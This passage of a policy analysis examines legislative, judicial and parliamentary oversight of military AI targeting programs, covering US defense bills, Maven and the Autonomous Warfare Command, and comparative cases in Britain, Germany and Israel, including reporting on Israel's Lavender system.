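The requirement to keep records may be the most useful. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators with a full log of how the site became a target could have seen when someone last checked it and what the software recommended. Records of near misses are also valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, which is why airlines collect them.

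It is unclear whether the rules would cover Maven. The Coons-Reed bill applies its reviews to any "artificial intelligence capability", and it puts software in the higher of two risk levels if a failure would severely affect a mission. Maven surely fits that description. But the bill also exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that this exemption applies to Maven, because Maven proposes targets but does not fire at them.

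Coons and Reed's bill would in practice replace Directive 3000.09, but it is weaker in one respect. The directive requires three senior officials to agree at each of its two reviews (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The bill would leave the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the weapon went into use. Emil Michael, who fought Anthropic over its limits on Claude, holds that post. The bill is stricter in that each approval would expire after three years, but at the pace of Maven's early development, software could go through about twelve 90-day update cycles in that time.

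The bill would also let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised ones. The secretary would have to notify the four congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A president could well treat an objection as advice, because the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling was about this kind of veto, which takes effect without a new law.

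The same text makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The committee wanted more AI under firmer rules, and a later secretary who wanted less AI would have to explain why the department was departing from a policy set by Congress. Still, a president could not rewrite the human-judgment requirement by memorandum, as Trump can rewrite the directive.

Some of the other proposals would have made more information public. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the testing office to publish its standards for AI in autonomous weapons, and would require regular reports to Congress on the weapons in development. The committee adopted substantial parts of the bill, though not necessarily these provisions.

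### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The version that the House narrowly passed in July 2026 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate text goes much further and sets many of the rules itself.

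The Senate bill has had more trouble. On July 14 a motion to begin debating it failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats blocked it because of the Iran war, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most House Democrats voted against the House bill for the same reason. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that supporting the bill meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification, which gave Senate Democrats another reason to object.

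Blocking the bill is a poor way to restrain the Pentagon. The military could still pay for its AI programs out of separate appropriations, but the bill's rules on how to use those programs would not become law. Democrats wrote most of those rules and were helping to delay the bill.

The House and Senate appear not to have released an agreed text by early December. That is late, but not alarmingly, since negotiators released the previous year's text on December 7 and Congress has passed such an act 65 years in a row. Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, expires with the current Congress, and the next Congress would have to start again.

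The spending bill is also late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the military was operating under another stopgap law. If that law affects Maven as the 2022 one did, it will hold spending on the program's budget line near the 2026 level, far below what the Pentagon wants for 2027. A delay could again restrain Maven more than any vote on it has.

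### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee's bill also includes a new four-star command for robotic and autonomous weapons, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth announced a similar command on September 30, more than three months later. In this case, senators were proposing an expansion themselves rather than checking one that the Pentagon had started.

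Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together and to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers to buy equipment and develop forces much as the Army or Navy does. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. A November 30 memo by the officials setting it up, obtained by Vincent, gives the schedule:

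- by December 4, instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- by December 31, talks with Congress about the special powers;
- by January 7, the Pentagon's choice of commander, for Trump to consider;
- by October 1, 2027, a command able to begin work.

Under the memo, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Since 1986, the law has let presidents set up combatant commands themselves, as George W. Bush did in 2007 with Africa Command, which carries out the strikes in Somalia. A new unified command therefore may not need the statutory approval that Vincent reports is required. But Hegseth probably does need Congress to give it powers that he does not already have.

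Hegseth also needs money for his new autonomous command. The start-up funds are supposed to come from a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its passage is in doubt, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to paying for core defense programs with this kind of one-time money, partly because stopgap funding laws do not extend it, according to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But only half the money from the last reconciliation bill had been committed almost a year after Congress passed it. Programs that draw on a large one-time fund can keep going for a while even if Congress refuses them new money.

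A statute would let Congress help define the command's duties, examine its budget, and attach conditions such as reports on civilian deaths. If Hegseth creates the command by delegation, legislators may learn how it works only by asking. But a command created this way is also easier to undo, because the next secretary can take the powers back.

Two earlier commands give some idea of how much a statute matters. Congress created Special Operations Command by law in 1986, despite resistance in the Pentagon, and gave it control over much of its own budget. It has since grown enormously. The Pentagon set up Joint Forces Command in 1999 without a statute of its own, and the Obama administration closed it in 2011 to save money. These are only two cases, though, and every president after September 11 wanted special operations forces regardless of the law. Senators do seem to think a statute protects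 a command. The contents list of their bill, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has separate sections on six existing regional commands, including those for Africa, the Middle East and Europe.

A permanent statute would probably strengthen review in the first few years and entrench the command after that. An expiry date would help limit the entrenchment. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years so that Congress has to reconsider them, and the same could apply to the command's special powers. An expiry date was an important reason Congress acted on the NSA's collection of phone records in 2015. The law behind the program was about to lapse, so its supporters needed votes to keep it, whereas usually opponents need votes to end a program.

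Waiting for a statute also has a drawback. Each military service will set up its own component of the new command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. By the time Congress acts, thousands of people could have jobs that depend on its decision.

### What the next Congress could demand

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on January 3, 2027. The majority in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and, in most cases, whether to issue subpoenas. Trump will keep the veto for two more years, and neither party is close to the two-thirds needed to override it. Opponents of a program will therefore have a better chance with powers that do not require a new law.

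Congress can influence a program through the Senate's power to confirm officers. If the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, the nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command will come before the new Senate early in the year. Senators could refuse to vote until they have seen the overdue update to Directive 3000.09, or until the nominee has explained who would be held responsible for a mistaken attack.

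Congress can also insist on reports that the law already requires. Basumallik and colleagues list several:

- The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it waives the directive's review of an autonomous weapon, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration.
- It must brief them within 30 days of changing the directive.
- It must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
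- A committee of senior officials must report by January 31, 2027, on how the Pentagon will govern advanced AI. As of June 2026 there was no public sign that it had met.
- The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, using standards due the previous June.

The last requirement covers systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year, so it should certainly include Maven, which has more than 100,000. The testing may be the best existing opportunity to find out how often the software is wrong. However, Congress set no minimum score and left the Pentagon to write the test for its own system. If Maven keeps growing at its recent rate, it will have several times as many users by the time the results are available.

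In the next budget, Congress could hold back part of the $2 billion request until the Pentagon hands over Maven's current error rates and its inquiry into the Minab strike. That would go further than the Senate bill, which already has sections on rules of engagement, civilian harm and notice of sensitive operations. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The threat to Hegseth's travel budget produced video of the boat strikes within weeks, and holding back part of the request would put far more money at stake. It would also expose members to the charge that they were withholding a weapon from troops at war, which may be why they started with the travel budget.

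## The same question in Britain, Germany and Israel

An American president can order strikes that Congress never voted for, and Congress rarely has the votes to override a veto. If these limits on Congress were the main reason American programs last, targeted killing and AI targeting should be easier to stop in countries with different constitutions. A British prime minister can lose office if the House of Commons withdraws its support. Germany's parliament votes on every large arms purchase, and Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on targeted killing.

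### Britain and the killing of Reyaad Khan

On August 21, 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old British member of the Islamic State, in Raqqa, Syria. By convention, British governments let the House of Commons debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency. The Commons had rejected strikes on Syria's government in 2013. In 2014 it approved strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq but required a separate vote before any in Syria, and that vote had not taken place when Khan was killed.

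Seventeen days after the strike that killed Khan, Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons about it and called it "a new departure", separate from the war in Iraq. On the same day, Britain's ambassador told the United Nations that it was part of Iraq's defense. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights investigated the contradiction. In *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), the committee accepted that the strike was part of the existing war. It also concluded that the government was willing to kill suspected terrorists outside any war as a last resort, although the government denied having a targeted killing policy.

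The committee asked what ministers meant by an "imminent" attack and which law would apply outside a war. Just Security's *UK Government's Disappointing Dodge on Drones* says the government took four months to send a few pages, which called many of the questions hypothetical. The government was more forthcoming about imminence, saying in a passage quoted in Statewatch's *UK* that states could act against further imminent attacks even with "no specific evidence of where such an attack will take place". The human rights group Reprieve pointed out that this is very close to the reading of "imminent" in the American white paper of 2011.

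A second committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, had clearance to read secrets. It saw 25 intelligence reports on Khan and said in April 2017 that he had posed a very serious threat. But ministers would not show it the submission they had based their decision on. They also limited what it could learn about the two other people in Khan's vehicle, arguing that this was a military matter outside its remit. The Commons defence committee could have asked about them, but the government might have refused it the intelligence.

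An election then weakened the report. The committee had finished it in December 2016 but received the government's redaction requests on April 12, 2017, six days before Theresa May announced an early election. To publish before Parliament dissolved, the committee accepted every redaction without the usual negotiation. Ministers responded in a statement that December (Parallel Parliament, 2017). *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report* (Defty, 2019) notes that the government had still not replied in detail two years after publication, although it had promised substantive replies within 60 days.

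Parliament therefore learned of the killing quickly but did not learn how ministers had decided on it. In December 2015 the Commons voted 397 to 223 to approve strikes in Syria, so later British strikes there had the parliamentary consent that this one lacked.

### What Labour kept and enlarged

Labour won the election of July 2024 after 14 years in opposition, and the strikes continued. The Ministry of Defence's *air strikes against Daesh* (2024) lists five between February 2025 and January 2026. In the first, the crew waited to strike until a man in northwestern Syria was alone and on foot, according to the UK government's *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2025). In June 2025 a drone killed a man on a motorcycle. Drone Wars' *The UK's forgotten war* (2025) cites local reports that the blast also injured someone else.

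Five strikes in about a year is a small campaign. The Reaper drone that carried out several of them retired in September 2025 after 18 years, according to UK Defence Journal's *British drone strike hits terrorists in Syria*. It served under seven prime ministers from both main parties.

Labour expanded AI targeting much more. Its 2025 defence review included a "Digital Targeting Web" to connect the forces' sensors and weapons, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. The government also promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during this Parliament, according to its *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. Janes reports that the 2026 investment plan would spend at least £17 billion between 2030 and 2035 on the targeting web and the data network beneath it. However, much of that may pay for ordinary networks.

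The Conservatives signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2022. In September 2025 Labour announced a wider partnership with the company, worth up to £750 million over five years. Some of the work would support the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. That December the Ministry of Defence announced a new three-year agreement with Palantir, worth £240.6 million and awarded without competition.

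The Ministry of Defence explained why in a legal notice, *UK5* (2025). It said another supplier would have to rebuild the underlying system and get it reapproved for secret work, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. This would be expensive and would disrupt military operations already under way. Few governments have described lock-in so plainly. But officials had to show that changing supplier would be disproportionately difficult before they could skip the competition, so they had a reason to emphasize the obstacles.

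Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 debate in which Members of Parliament questioned the deal. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that Labour "took over what the Tories started in 2022" and had improved it. When two members asked for an exit strategy, Pollard described useful protections but not a plan for leaving. He said that the data stayed in Britain under the ministry's control, that Palantir could change nothing without the ministry's consent, and that the ministry kept all contracts under review.

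The law required the ministry to publish the contract within 90 days or explain why it was withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that it did neither. *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that Palantir had also led a closed review of how the ministry buys software. The company made 35 proposals, including expanding existing contracts without new competition, and the ministry rejected only one outright.

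Political pressure on Britain to stop using Palantir grew during 2026. In June a Commons committee called the country's reliance on the company an "unacceptable point of weakness" (Reuters, *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness*, 2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and replaced many of Keir Starmer's allies in the Cabinet (Lawless, *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*, 2026). By October Labour members were calling for an end to the contracts, and the government was reportedly looking for British alternatives (Colbert, *Revealed*, 2026).

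The committee had urged ministers to use a break clause in Palantir's contract with the National Health Service. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a health minister told Parliament in November that the contract would run until 2029, with a new tender from late 2027. If ministers need that long to replace a hospital data system, they will probably not replace a military one sooner. The defence agreement ends in March 2029, a few months before the last possible date for the next general election.

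### Germany's votes on drones

Germany began flying unarmed Israeli drones in Afghanistan in 2010. Defense ministers from the Christian Democrats, the main center-right party, spent much of the next decade trying to get armed ones. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, must approve armed missions abroad, usually for a year at a time. Its budget committee must also approve each military contract worth more than €25 million before the defense ministry can sign.

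Germany's defense ministry prepares a purchase proposal, which the finance ministry sends to the budget committee. The defense committee gives its opinion, and the budget committee votes. Coalition parties normally promise not to vote against each other, so any one of them can stop a purchase by refusing to support it. The Social Democrats, the main center-left party, did this twice.

| When | Governing parties | Decision |
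|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | The Social Democrats blocked a lease of Heron TP drones, which can carry weapons |
| June 2018 | The same | The budget committee approved the lease, for nearly €900 million, without weapons |
| December 2020 | The same | The Social Democrats refused to arm the drones |
| April 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats | The committee approved 140 missiles for them, for about €150 million |
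| February 2026 | Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | The committee approved the first large contracts for attack drones, initially worth more than €500 million |

In 2020 supporters of armed drones argued that one already overhead could help German soldiers under fire. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the Social Democrats' two leaders, replied that the line between defending soldiers and killing by joystick was extremely thin. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's defense spokesman, resigned from that post in protest.

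The Social Democrats changed their mind before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They agreed to arm the drones in a coalition agreement of November 2021, which also rejected extrajudicial killings, including by drone. German troops had by then left Afghanistan, the mission that supporters of armed drones had cited most. Two other factors probably helped. Azerbaijan's successful use of drones against Armenia in late 2020 had impressed many European defense experts, and the Free Democrats, a new coalition partner, wanted armed drones. The invasion then made the vote itself much easier.

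It probably matters more for the purchases of 2026. The German companies Helsing and Stark make small drones that fly into their targets and explode, with software that helps them track a target when an enemy jams their signals. These drones raise harder questions about autonomy than the Heron TP, which a crew flies from the ground. Yet the ministry went from testing them to winning approval in about a year, and much of the public argument was about Peter Thiel, the Palantir co-founder, who has invested in Stark.

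Germany's rule lets legislators refuse a weapon before anyone depends on it, when refusing is easiest. The rule is much less useful afterward, because a software update that changes how a drone recognizes targets needs no vote unless it comes with another large contract.

The rule also applies only to German purchases. In March 2025 a NATO agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System for the alliance's operational headquarters, six months after NATO set out what it needed. The budget committee did not have to approve that contract, although German officers serve at the headquarters.

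### Israel's court and its targeting software

Israel openly acknowledged a policy of targeted killing in November 2000, early in the second Palestinian uprising. By the end of 2005 it had killed nearly 300 members of armed groups this way, and about 150 civilians who were nearby, according to the petitioners' figures in the Supreme Court's judgment. Two human rights groups had asked the court to ban the practice in 2002. In December 2006 it declined to ban targeted killing or to approve it in general, and set conditions for each strike:

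- The army needs strong and convincing information about who the target is and what the person has done.
- It may not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk to soldiers or civilians.
- The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage.
- Afterward there must be a thorough, independent investigation, and compensation for innocent victims where appropriate.

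Some of the court's requirements resemble Obama's 2013 strike rules, but an Israeli prime minister cannot revoke a court judgment by signing an order. The judgment is harder to enforce, since the court expected to review strikes after they happened. In 2008 the newspaper Haaretz reported, from leaked army documents, that commanders had approved killing wanted men in the West Bank whom soldiers might have been able to arrest. Officials denied breaking the ruling, and the soldier who had leaked the documents went to prison.

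Investigations have also been slow. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and killed 13 civilians. A commission reported on the strike in 2011, by which time three prime ministers had held office. It found that the civilian deaths were disproportionate and blamed faulty intelligence, but it found no crime.

The army's AI targeting began after the judgment. In 2019, while Benjamin Netanyahu was prime minister, the army set up a directorate to produce targets, and it used AI in the Gaza fighting of May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, later said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. That is a 730-fold increase if the system kept up the pace all year, but these figures do not measure how many of the targets were correct.

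Naftali Bennett replaced Netanyahu in June 2021, and Yair Lapid took over a year later. Their coalition included right-wing nationalists, a left-wing party and an Arab one. There is no public sign that it restricted the software, and it continued targeted killing. In August 2022, Lapid's government opened a three-day campaign in Gaza by killing a commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The change of leadership was only partial, because Kochavi and the defense minister, Benny Gantz, had served under Netanyahu and kept their posts.

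Netanyahu returned to office in December 2022. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the army used AI targeting on a far larger scale. It acknowledges using a system called the Gospel, which helps propose buildings and other sites to attack. The army's account of Lavender, which covers people rather than sites, differs sharply from what six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, in April 2024.

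| | The officers, in +972 Magazine | The army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It rated how likely people were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 | It is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and does not list people to attack |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10 percent, in a sample the army checked | No published figure |
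| Civilians | Early in the war, up to 15 or 20 deaths allowed for a junior militant | Commanders weigh proportionality for each strike |

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the sample. But the army mostly describes what analysts are supposed to do, and many of them may still have done much less in the first weeks of the war. A 20-second review would be very hard to reconcile with the court's demand for strong and convincing information. The court does not appear to have ruled on the software.

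According to the officers, the biggest change came about two weeks into the war, when the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. It followed an attack and came months after the last change of government.

### Committees that can see secrets but not operations

British legislators could examine Khan's killing partly because the operation was over. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether oversight bodies in six democracies could lawfully be told about an operation earlier. They considered a hypothetical rule requiring a government to tell such a body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon.

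All of the six bodies except India's have a legal route to classified information and can meet in secret. But at most one, the American intelligence committees counted as one body, could receive the notice under existing law, and only for intelligence operations.

| Country | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Britain | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is not ongoing |
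| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces |
| India | The committee has no right to classified briefings |
| United States | Military cyber operations go to other committees, in quarterly briefings |

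Several of these limits are in the same laws that grant access to secrets. Malik and colleagues think legislators got that access in exchange for promising not to interfere with operations in progress. They prefer Canada's version, which they did not score. A Canadian minister can block a review of an ongoing activity, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends.

The study is limited because it covers cyber weapons and relies on the researchers' own scores. When they had three copies of a language model score the same bodies, the copies matched their scores exactly in only 53 percent of cases, though all three agreed that only one body could clearly receive the notice. Choosing one body per country also makes Germany look weaker than it is on drones, since the Bundestag controls those through its budget and defense committees. Khan's case suggests that Canada's rule would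 not be enough, because British ministers withheld their reasoning long after the strike.

### Which differences seem to matter

Parliamentary votes held before a purchase had the clearest effect. They kept German drones unarmed for years, although the defense ministry wanted to arm them, and nothing in the British or Israeli record compares. Britain's votes on going to war are a weaker check, because the government decides what counts as an emergency that justifies skipping a vote. They did matter in 2013, when Cameron lost a vote on striking Syria's government and dropped the plan.

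Coalition governments limited these programs only when a partner objected. Germany's Social Democrats blocked armed drones from within a coalition, while Israel's 2021 coalition, whose members were much more varied, did not restrict AI targeting. Israel's court set the most durable limits of any court in the three countries, but judges who rule years after a strike can do little about software that proposes a hundred targets a day.

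Threat is the hardest explanation to judge. Israel faces the most immediate danger of the three and has the most continuous programs, which fits the view that governments keep what they think they need. But Germany agreed to arm its drones before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which supposedly prompted the decision.

Three countries are too few to separate these four influences. If each influence were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and three countries can cover at most three of them. The countries are also not independent of each other or of the United States. Germany's armed drones are Israeli, Britain's Reapers were American, and Palantir supplies Britain, NATO and the Pentagon. A program might persist in several countries because they share a supplier, regardless of their constitutions.

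The comparison still shows that these programs also outlast changes of government outside the United States. It shows much less about how a program ends, because Germany's long refusal kept a capability from starting rather than ending an existing one. No government in the three countries has taken office promising to scrap its armed drones or targeting software and then tried to do so.
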